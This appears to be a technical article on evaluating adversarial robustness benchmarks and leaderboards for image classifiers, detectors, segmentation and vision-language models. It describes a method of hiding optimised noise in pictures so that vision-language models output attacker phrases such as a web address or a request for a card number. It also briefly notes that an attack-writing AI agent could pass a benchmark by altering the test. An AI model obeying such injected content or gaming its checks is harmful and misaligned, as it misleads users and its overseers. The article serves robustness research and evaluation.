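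Two of the 11 defences are certified, but their guarantees hold only under strict assumptions about the number and size of patches. With one T-SEA patch on YOLOv3, they reached an AP of about 69, compared with 87 for NutNet. The guarantees also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, a benefit that AP under one known attack does not measure.

### Segmentation

In segmentation, pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that get the correct label. Mean IoU, the usual measure of overlap, compares the predicted and true areas for each class and averages the results. The two metrics can rank attacks in opposite orders because large areas dominate pixel accuracy, while mean IoU gives every class the same weight.

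Suppose an image has 9,500 road pixels and 500 pedestrian pixels, and the model labels them all correctly before the attack. Attack A makes the model label all 500 pedestrian pixels as road. Attack B makes it label 1,500 road pixels as pedestrian.

| | Pixel accuracy | Road IoU | Pedestrian IoU | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 95% | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Attack B | 85% | 84.2% | 25% | 54.6% |

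Attack B is stronger by pixel accuracy and attack A by mean IoU. Attack A is the one that removes the pedestrian.

Mean IoU can also hide failures on small objects, because testers usually add up each class's intersection and union pixels over the whole test set before dividing. If a model correctly labels a pedestrian of 10,000 pixels in one image and misses one of 100 pixels in another, the combined pedestrian IoU is 99%, while the average over the two images is 50%. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) warns of this problem with both pixel accuracy and the combined form of mean IoU.

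*Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) compares the model's output with the true labels for untargeted attacks and with the attacker's chosen labels for targeted ones. A low mean IoU therefore indicates a strong untargeted attack but a weak targeted one. The paper's pixel accuracy excludes the pixels under the patch, so it measures only the damage elsewhere in the image.

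*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) introduced the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), the closest thing to a standard test for segmentation models. SEA combines three white-box attacks, two aimed at pixel accuracy and one at mean IoU. For pixel accuracy, the tester keeps the most damaging result for each image. This doesn't work for mean IoU, which uses pixel counts summed over all images, so the most damaging result for one image can depend on the results chosen for the others.

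SEA gave lower pixel accuracy and mean IoU than two earlier attacks, SegPGD and CosPGD, across six models and several budgets, with one exception for mean IoU. But it includes no query-based attack, so it could overestimate the robustness of a defence that only obscures gradients.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* runs SEA, ALMAProx and several new attacks on every image. This larger set is a better starting point for a new comparison, which should also include later attacks such as *TsallisPGD* (2026).

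### Disturbing an answer and forcing one

An untargeted attack on a vision-language model only has to make the model answer a question about an image incorrectly. In the question-answering test by Fox and colleagues, Llama 3.2 Vision lost less accuracy than LLaVA, but it was also less accurate on clean images, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

A targeted attack has to make the model give a particular answer, such as a link to the attacker's website. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, measured both effects on the same responses. Their attack combines two published methods:

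1. Optimise a single image so that several surrogate models produce a chosen phrase, whatever question the user asks.
2. Use AnyAttack, a pretrained network, to turn that image into faint noise, and add the noise to an ordinary picture with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255.
3. Ask a model the same question about the clean and altered pictures, and compare the answers.

The experiment used seven phrases, including "visit www.example.com" and "tell me your card number", seven pictures, three sets of surrogates and 15 harmless questions. It attacked the surrogate models themselves and produced 6,615 pairs of answers from four models.

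One of the four, BLIP-2, accounts for a third of the pairs and never changed its answer. Liu and Lao report in their appendix that it repeated the question for both the clean and altered pictures. Since it wasn't answering the question, the attack couldn't make its answers worse, and these pairs give little evidence about robustness. Liu and Lao nevertheless call it immune and suggest that its architecture filters out the noise. The last column shows the results recalculated without BLIP-2's pairs.

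| Outcome | All 6,615 pairs | 4,410 pairs without BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording changed noticeably | 66.4% | 99.5% |
| Content changed substantially or completely | 46.6% | 70.0% |
| Any content related to the target | 0.76% | 1.13% |
| Target phrase or something close in meaning | 0.29% | 0.43% |
| Target phrase itself | 0.03% | 0.05% |

The attack changed the model's answer far more often than it produced the answer the attacker chose. Liu and Lao put the ratio at roughly 90 (66.4% divided by 0.756%). The 66.4% includes some answers in which only the wording changed, because a program counted any answer whose similarity to the original was below 0.85 as changed. Using the 46.6% figure, which is based on content, the ratio is about 62.

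The phrase itself appeared in only two of the 6,615 answers. In the case Liu and Lao describe, the model correctly transcribed Python code from a clean screenshot but described the altered screenshot as a web browser and gave the address www.example.com. With the card-number phrase, a model described a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an "account number", which counts as close in meaning.

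The low rate of forced answers describes this combination of methods and doesn't show that forced answers are rare in general. Liu and Lao suspect that the second step destroys much of the phrase, but they did not test the image from the first step on its own. They also cite earlier white-box attacks that made models produce chosen web addresses with perturbation budgets as small as 1/255.

Their design also lacks a random-noise control. At a budget of 16/255, random noise might also change many answers, particularly when the program counts small changes in wording. Without that control, nobody can tell how much of the effect comes from the attack's optimisation.

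### Using an AI model as the judge

Liu and Lao used another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to judge the answers, because a program can search for an exact phrase but can't easily determine whether "account number" is close enough to "card number". For each pair, they gave it the target phrase, the question and both answers, and it rated how much the answer had changed and how much target content it contained. They varied the order of the answers because AI judges tend to favour whichever comes first.

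To check the judge, they had Claude Opus 4.7 independently rate about 100 of the same pairs. They call this a check against a "human labeller", but no human was involved. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.77 for target content and 0.50 for the amount of change (0.64 with partial credit for near misses). Two AI models may make the same mistakes, so a sample rated by people would be a stronger check.

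Target content appeared in fewer than 1% of answers, so a random sample of 100 pairs might include only one positive case. Liu and Lao therefore added ten known positive cases. DeepSeek missed four of the nine milder cases that Claude had marked. This suggests that the true rate of target content could be somewhat higher than 0.76%, but it would still be far below the rate of disturbance.

The judge also received labels showing which answer came from the altered picture. These could bias it toward finding a change, and they would be easy to hide when the task is to rate how much two answers differ. But Liu and Lao published the judge's instructions and every verdict, so other researchers can repeat the scoring exactly or try a different judge. Running DeepSeek again gave the same verdict on about 95% of pairs. A comparison of two attacks should use the same judge, version and instructions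 for both, because a difference of a few points could otherwise come from the judge.

### Detectors and vision-language models on one scale

Some vision-language models can also draw a box around a person when asked. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) compared five of these with six detectors by testing whether each model missed a person wearing a patch. They used each model's weights to build a patch for it, then pasted the patch onto 331 test photographs, each showing one person. They did not print any of the patches, so "physical" in the title refers to the kind of attack, not to how they tested it.

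A patch can make a model miss a person simply by covering part of them. To account for this, Liang and colleagues first tested a plain grey patch and kept only the images in which the model still found the person. The conditional attack success rate is the share of these images in which the adversarial patch makes the model miss the person. Suppose a model misses 40 of 100 people with the grey patch, and the same 40 plus 30 more with the adversarial patch. The conditional rate is 30 out of the remaining 60, or 50%, whereas subtracting the two miss rates gives 30 percentage points.

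This leaves each model with its own set of images. Only 305 of the 999 street scenes in a second test set remained for InternVL3-2B, one of the vision-language models.

Liang and colleagues also divide the failures into three kinds. Here are the results for five models on the 331 photographs, as percentages of the images each model kept:

| Model | Type | Conditional success | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
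|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | detector | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| GDINO-Tiny | detector | 63.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 |
| InternVL3-2B | vision-language | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | vision-language | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | vision-language | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 |

Reportedly, vision-language models can be as vulnerable as detectors, and how they fail depends largely on how they write their output. InternVL3-2B begins each box with a special token, so a patch that suppresses this token removes the box. Qwen3-VL-2B writes the coordinates as ordinary text and always produces some kind of box.

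The attack tries to suppress the start of the box, which suits models like InternVL3-2B much better than the others. Among the vision-language models, it succeeded least often against the three that write coordinates as text. Their apparent robustness could partly be due to this mismatch, and an attack designed to move the box might do much better against them.

Liang and colleagues count a person as undetected if no box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one. A box around the upper 45% of a person's body would therefore count as "elsewhere", although all of it lies on the person. Cao and colleagues would count the same person as detected and assume that a car would stop. Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous than no box, because the system has no sign that anything is wrong and may misjudge the person's distance from the size of the box. Neither team tested a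 complete vehicle, so it's unclear who is right. For some models, the attack's success rate depends heavily on the IoU threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the success rate against Qwen3-VL-2B from 20.1% to 95.6%, and the model still drew a box in every one of those successful attacks.

Using photographs that each show one person avoids confusion about which person the model should find, but it leaves out crowds, where detectors often struggle. It also gives detectors a small advantage, because a detector succeeds if any of its boxes fits and isn't penalized for extra false boxes, while a vision-language model usually outputs only one box. The instructions also differed between models, and Qwen3-VL-2B and PaliGemma 2 were asked to find every person in the image.

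If a vision-language model replies with anything other than a valid box, the test counts the person as missed. This is reasonable for a robot that needs coordinates, but it treats a formatting mistake as a failure to detect the person. For example, "the person is in the centre" would count the same as no reply. Counting malformed replies separately would show how often this happens.

The wording of the request has a larger effect. With the patch unchanged, three other wordings raised the success rate against MiniCPM-V 4.6 from 9.2% to between 19.7% and 42.7%. For InternVL3-2B, other wordings lowered the rate from 57.7% to as low as 28.0%. A ranking based on one wording per model is therefore unreliable, and MiniCPM-V's rank as the most robust model may not mean much.

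**Confidence thresholds.** Vision-language models give no confidence score, so their boxes need no threshold. For detectors, Liang and colleagues used 0.5 for those with a fixed list of classes and 0.3 for those that search for whatever the user names, because these are the customary values. They also reported what happens at 0.1:

| Detector | Usual threshold | Success at the usual threshold | Success at 0.1 |
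|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.5 | 78.3 | 67.2 |
| YOLO26s | 0.5 | 65.3 | 40.7 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 0.5 | 61.9 | 34.7 |
| YOLO-World | 0.3 | 18.2 | 11.1 |
| GDINO-Tiny | 0.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 |
| GDINO-Base | 0.3 | 54.9 | 3.6 |

At the usual thresholds, GDINO-Tiny looks slightly more vulnerable than RT-DETRv2, but at a threshold of 0.1, the patch succeeds almost eight times as often against RT-DETRv2 as against GDINO-Tiny. The 57.7% success rate against InternVL3-2B, a vision-language model, is higher than the rates for two of the six detectors at their usual thresholds and five of the six at 0.1.

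Using 0.1 for every detector wouldn't be fair either, because a score of 0.1 can mean different things in different models, and a low threshold lets in more false boxes, which this test doesn't count. It would be better to choose each detector's threshold so that all of them produce the same number of false boxes per clean image, then keep those thresholds for the attack.

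## Building and reading a leaderboard

A leaderboard applies the same test to new entries for years, whereas a paper compares attacks or models once. Some leaderboards rank models under a fixed attack, and others rank attacks on fixed models. Both kinds list names next to percentages, so readers can easily confuse them.

CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Attacks* page ranks three results by attack success rate, but all three use AutoAttack, so the order shows only which model is weakest. The rates are 100% against an undefended ResNet, and 29.3% and 28.8% against two defended models. They are calculated as 100 minus robust accuracy, so they include mistakes the models make on clean images, which account for 6.75 of the 29.3 points.

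### Choices to settle before the first entry

| Choice | Board that ranks models | Board that ranks attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Task and images | one task and a fixed test set | one task and a fixed test set |
| Norm and ε | one norm, usually one ε | one norm, with one ε or a whole curve |
| Admission | models that the standard attack can test properly | attacks with the same access and budget |
| Held fixed | the standard attack | the victims' weights |
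| Submission | weights, code and a description | code, settings and a description |
| Re-evaluation | organisers rerun the standard attack | organisers rerun the submitted attack |
| Versions | attack, preprocessing and software | victims, preprocessing and software |
| Correction | lower the score when a stronger attack appears | replace the score when the code was faulty |

The last row differs because a model's measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, and someone may find a stronger attack years after the model was added to the leaderboard. An attack's success rate on saved victim models stays valid, but other attacks can achieve higher rates.

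*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes problems with several earlier attempts to rank defences. Two competitions, in 2017 and 2018, had deadlines, so their results soon went out of date. RobustML collected claims and outside evaluations, but it ran no attacks itself and received too few of these evaluations. Another leaderboard tested every model with only the RayS attack, and its scores tended to be too high.

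DEEPSEC averaged results over several attacks. A model that has 60% accuracy under nine attacks and 0% under a tenth would average 54%, even though an attacker would choose the tenth.

Leaderboards for attacks can include too few victim models. Croce and colleagues note that researchers often tested new ℓ∞ attacks on the same two well-known defences. On the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, the best attack led the second by 0.03 percentage points, or three images out of 10,000, and the second led the third by 0.04 points, or four images.

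### How RobustBench tests a model

RobustBench ranks image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It sets ε to 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2 for the CIFAR datasets, and to 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Other leaderboards cover common image corruptions such as fog.

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model because no standard attack tests them reliably:

- **Models with zero gradients.** Rounding the input, for example, can leave a gradient attack with no direction to follow.
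- **Models with randomness.** The same image can get different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy needs a different definition, and the noise makes gradients harder to estimate.
- **Models that run an optimisation loop for each prediction.** Computing a gradient through the loop is difficult or extremely expensive.

Most defences of these kinds make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. But the second rule also excludes randomised smoothing, which can provide mathematical guarantees. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules could bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax the rules if reliable standard tests become available.

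Every admitted model faces AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in this order:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD with the difference of logits ratio loss.
3. A targeted version of FAB, the minimum-norm attack.
4. Square, the only one of the four that uses no gradients.

Each attack gets only the images on which the earlier ones failed. In the project's instructions, Croce and colleagues run the first two attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model classifies 46 of the clean images correctly. The first attack fools it on 19 of these, and the second on one of the remaining 27. That leaves 26 correct, or 52%, compared with 58% under a plain PGD attack. The same model has 59.53% robust accuracy on the full leaderboard, so 50 images are enough to check the software but not to rank a model.

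The order saves computation, because the later attacks have few images left to try when the model is weak. But it also means the log can't be used to rank the four attacks. Square might fool the model on most images if it ran first, yet fool it on no additional images when it runs last.

AutoAttack warns of a possible problem if Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. An attack that doesn't use gradients shouldn't do much better than attacks that do, so such a drop suggests that the gradients are misleading. This happened with the defence k-Winners-Take-All. Its inventors reported 52.4% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square 30 times instead of once, the figure fell to 7.40%.

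To add a model, researchers must have a public paper and share the weights with the organisers, who repeat the evaluation. A model can appear temporarily without its weights, but the board marks it as unverified. Anyone can also submit a stronger attack on an existing entry. The board then shows the entry's score under AutoAttack and its "best known" score, which is the lowest anyone has found.

Versions of the evaluation code and software libraries need recording too. In May 2022, Croce and colleagues corrected the preprocessing on a leaderboard for corrupted ImageNet images. Their code had enlarged and cropped images that were already the right size, and fixing it swapped the ranks of the top two models. They warn that even clean accuracy on ImageNet can vary slightly with the version of the software library.

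### A correction that changed the order

The top two models on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ℓ∞ leaderboard are a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images and the same model with MeanSparse, an extra step that removes small variations in the network's internal features. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.67% for the original and 44.78% for the modified version, so MeanSparse appeared to add about two percentage points.

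A tailored attack then cut the modified model's score to 42.25%. The attack used APGD with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which replaces a hard-to-differentiate part of the network with a smoother function when computing the gradient. The original model's best known score is 42.66%, so the original now ranks first, by 41 images out of 10,000.

The same thing happened on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 board. The table lists every case on the two boards where a model that adds a step to another listed model lost more than half a point to a tailored attack. For the original model, the table gives the best known score.

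| Board | Added step | Original model | With the step, AutoAttack | With the step, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | MeanSparse | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | neural ODE block | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

In all four cases, the step seemed to improve the model under AutoAttack but turned out to make it slightly worse. The last correction came from a transfer attack that used the original model as the surrogate. AutoAttack's warning system flagged the neural ODE model but none of the MeanSparse models. Perhaps MeanSparse weakened the gradients, but not enough for Square to do better than the gradient-based attacks.

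Readers who use only the AutoAttack column will pick the wrong leader. For example, Bunzel's VanillaBench lists the top CIFAR-10 model at 75.28%, but the tailored attack cut that figure to 73.10%.

Most entries have changed much less. Of the 99 on the CIFAR-10 board in April 2026, 83 had the same score in both columns, and another 11 had scores that differed by at most 0.13 points. The board does not show whether this is because AutoAttack is accurate for nearly all of them or because nobody has tried a tailored attack on most of them.

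### How current are the boards?

These were the leading models in spring 2026, by best known robust accuracy:

| Board | Date | Leading architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 2 April | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 3 April | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 22 May | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54 | 84.97 |
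| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 22 May | Swin-L | 78.62 | 59.68 |

The last two rows come from Croce and colleagues' list of downloadable models, which leaves out a few entries that appear on the full leaderboards.

RobustBench's front page describes the leaderboard as up to date and actively maintained, but this no longer seems to be true. None of its four lists includes a paper from after 2024, and the latest news item in the project's description is from May 2022. The lists are still useful as a collection of tested models, but a model may be missing only because nobody submitted it.

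The best published result can be well ahead of the top entry on a leaderboard. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, for a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. The model isn't on the leaderboard, but it would beat the listed leader by more than 11 points if the test used the leaderboard's ε. A paper that calls its defence the best because it beats the top entry should therefore also compare it with recent papers.

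### Ranking models by whole curves

Each of these scores applies to a single ε. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed an alternative that measures the whole robustness curve. They tested 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each model and norm.

They first ran AutoAttack at ten values of ε and ranked the models at each. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two.

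An existing ℓ2 leaderboard would probably be more stable than this. Only five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models were trained against ℓ2 perturbations, while the others were trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 or ℓ0. Rankings are also bound to shift somewhat over a wide range of ε, because the order near zero mostly reflects clean accuracy and nearly every model fails at very large values.

**Building the ensembles.** Scionis and colleagues measured the curves with their ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which they built from records of each attack's progress against 17 of the models. The records included restarts from random points and runs aimed at particular wrong labels. They built each ensemble one purchase at a time, choosing whichever extra queries (forward and backward passes) gave

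(increase in average optimality score) / (number of extra queries)

its highest value, using the optimality score from AttackBench. Suppose 200 more queries for one attack would raise the score by 0.4 points, and 1,000 more for another would raise it by 1 point. The procedure buys the first, because it gains twice as much per query.

It saves the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Each larger version contains the smaller ones, so a tester can start with the smallest and extend it later. The division of queries among attacks depends on the norm. Under ℓ0, σ-zero gets 8,500 of the 12,000 queries, and under ℓ∞, the minimum-norm version of APGD gets 7,500.

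**Results on held-out models.** The other 13 models were not used to build the ensembles. The table shows on how many of them the 12,000-query ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack. The last column gives the average difference in robust accuracy at the standard ε, where a positive number means the ensemble was stronger.

| Norm | Whole curve | Standard ε | Average difference at standard ε |
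|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | +0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | +1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version to compare. The ensemble's optimality scores there ranged from 98.1 to 99.8 on the held-out models.

Average optimality scores on the 13 held-out models were within 0.4 points of those on the 17 used for construction. This is encouraging, but nine of the 13 come from the same paper or code library as one of the 17, so unrelated defences would be a harder test. Scionis and colleagues also had to estimate AutoAttack's curves by joining ten points with straight lines. Under ℓ∞, the ensemble's average lead over the whole curve is only about 0.3 points, so the estimate could affect the result.

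AutoAttack needs fewer queries than the ensemble for a single ε. It used at most 7,006 per image on the held-out models at the standard ε, and far fewer on weak models, while the ensemble used 12,000. Under ℓ∞, the ensemble was also usually slightly weaker at that ε. But one run of the ensemble gives the whole curve, while AutoAttack has to start again for every ε.

Croce and colleagues say they will replace AutoAttack if a standard attack consistently beats it with similar compute. The ensembles don't meet that condition under ℓ∞, but they seem to under ℓ2, where even the 4,000-query version did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models. However, the gains came from models trained for other norms. On the four CIFAR-10 models trained for ℓ2, the two methods' results differed by at most 0.1 points. The ensembles are therefore most useful for whole curves, for sparse changes, and for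 testing a model outside the norm it was trained for.

### When only one ε matters

Scionis and colleagues then rank the models by a defence index. For each image, they take the largest distance that any model in the pool forces the attacks to reach. These distances form the curve of an imaginary best defence, and

defence index = area under the model's curve / area under the best defence's curve

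The area under a curve is the average distance, as it was for attacks. Here is an example with two models and four images, where 0 means that the model was wrong before the attack:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Model Q | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Best defence | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 1 |

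Model Q has a much higher index, but at ε = 0.5 it classifies only two of the four images correctly, while model P classifies three. If attackers can't make changes larger than 0.5, Q's extra resistance beyond that point doesn't help.

This happens with real models too. These are three of the CIFAR-10 models under ℓ2, with results from the 12,000-query ensemble:

| Model trained against | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | Defence index |
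|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ changes (C19) | 70.3 | 59.5 |
| ℓ1 changes (C8) | 62.2 | 73.9 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes (C9) | 58.9 | 60.4 |

The model with the lowest index is the best of the three at ε = 0.5, by 8.1 points. C9 has a slightly higher index than C19 but is 11.4 points worse at that ε.

A defence also scores higher on the index for resisting very large changes. According to Croce and colleagues, the usual limits are small enough that the correct label should stay the same. The defence index has no such limit and continues until the attacks have beaten the best defence on every image. Stopping the area at the largest ε that matters in practice would fix this, but the tester would again have to choose a limit.

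Scionis and colleagues themselves advise looking at where on the curve robustness matters, because the area under it doesn't show whether a model is stronger against small or large changes. A leaderboard could show the full curve and let readers sort by robust accuracy at any ε. The index would then be a reasonable default for readers with no particular ε in mind.

Each norm should also have its own leaderboard. Model C6 has the highest index under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 but ranks 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2.

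Nested ensembles can save time when a new model is clearly weak. If its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below a rival's curve after 12,000, more queries can only lower it further. Scionis and colleagues would reject the new model at that point, which is sensible. But the rival's curve is also an upper bound, and a tailored attack could still lower it.

### Tuning to the benchmark

If a team trains 20 versions of a defence and submits the one with the highest score under AutoAttack, that version may be more robust than the others, or AutoAttack may be worse at finding adversarial examples for it. Choosing the highest score favours both kinds of version, so the winning score will tend to overstate robustness even if everyone acts in good faith. An attack's results tend to be inflated in the same way when researchers keep adjusting it on the same few models.

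An adaptive attack is the best check because its designer looks for why the standard attack failed. The corrections on RobustBench came from quite simple changes, such as smoothing over one step of the network, using the original model's gradients, or restarting Square more often. Croce and colleagues point out that the adaptive tests a defence's inventors run themselves may not be enough, since other researchers later broke many defences that had passed them.

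Researchers sometimes lower their own defence's score by testing it against more attacks. MixedNUTS, which proposes a defence that combines several networks, reports 69.71% on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive version of AutoAttack and 70.08% under the standard version. A leaderboard that ranks defences by their lowest known accuracy puts such researchers at a disadvantage against those who ran no extra tests.

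The "best known" column compares models that have had very different amounts of scrutiny. Researchers aim most tailored attacks at the top few, so a model in tenth place could rise just because nobody has examined it closely. On a fairer board, experts would spend the same amount of time on every model near the top, but that is expensive. The organizers could also keep some test images private, so that teams can't choose between versions of a model using the images that decide the ranking.

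### AI agents that write the attacks

AI agents could greatly reduce the human effort that adaptive tests require. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) gave language-model agents the description and code of a defence and asked them to write a program that produces adversarial examples against it. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the defences written as teaching exercises and 37% of those in researchers' own code.

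Success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences, and Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises but only 30% of the real defences.

Even running the real defences was difficult. Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with public code. After spending a few hours on each, they could reproduce only 46. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, since some had more than one. A leaderboard that collects working models when they are new avoids much of this trouble.

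They also warn that a successful attack in their benchmark isn't conclusive evidence against the original defence, because some implementations were simplified or had poor settings. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the language models might have seen in training. But giving the agents the relevant attack paper did not improve their results much, so memory probably explains little of their success.

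The 37% dates from July 2025, and nobody appears to have published a newer test of agents on image defences. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the current figure is probably higher. *Claudini* (2026) provides similar evidence from attacks on language models, where agents repeatedly proposed and tested new algorithms and found some that beat more than 30 existing methods.

AI agents that write adaptive attacks weaken the argument that such attacks are too slow and too varied for a leaderboard's standard test. The organisers could test every model by giving an agent the same instructions, computing budget and time, and rerun the test on old entries when a better agent comes out. The attack code would differ between models, but the effort would be equal. The organisers would need to record the agent's version and publish each successful attack.

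The leaderboard should use its own software to check that each altered image is within ε of the original and that the unmodified model misclassifies it, so that an agent can't succeed by changing the test. An agent's failure to break a defence would still be weak evidence that the defence is robust, because a better attacker might break many of the 63% of defences that the agents failed to break.

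### A checklist for reading a board

1. **What changes from row to row?** If it is the model, the board does not rank attacks.
2. **Do the task, norm and ε match the intended use?** If not, look for a curve or another board.
3. **What do the rules exclude?** A type of defence may be missing because the standard attack can't test it.
4. **Which score sets the order?** Use the best known result and read any notes beside it.
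5. **How hard has anyone tried to break the leaders?** Look for warnings and tailored attacks, and treat an untested leader with caution.
6. **Who ran the test?** A score that the organisers reproduced from the actual weights is more reliable than one from the submitter.
7. **How old are the latest entry and the latest correction?** If the board has gone quiet, search for newer models and attacks.
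8. **Is the lead large enough to matter?** Convert it into a number of images and allow for sampling error.
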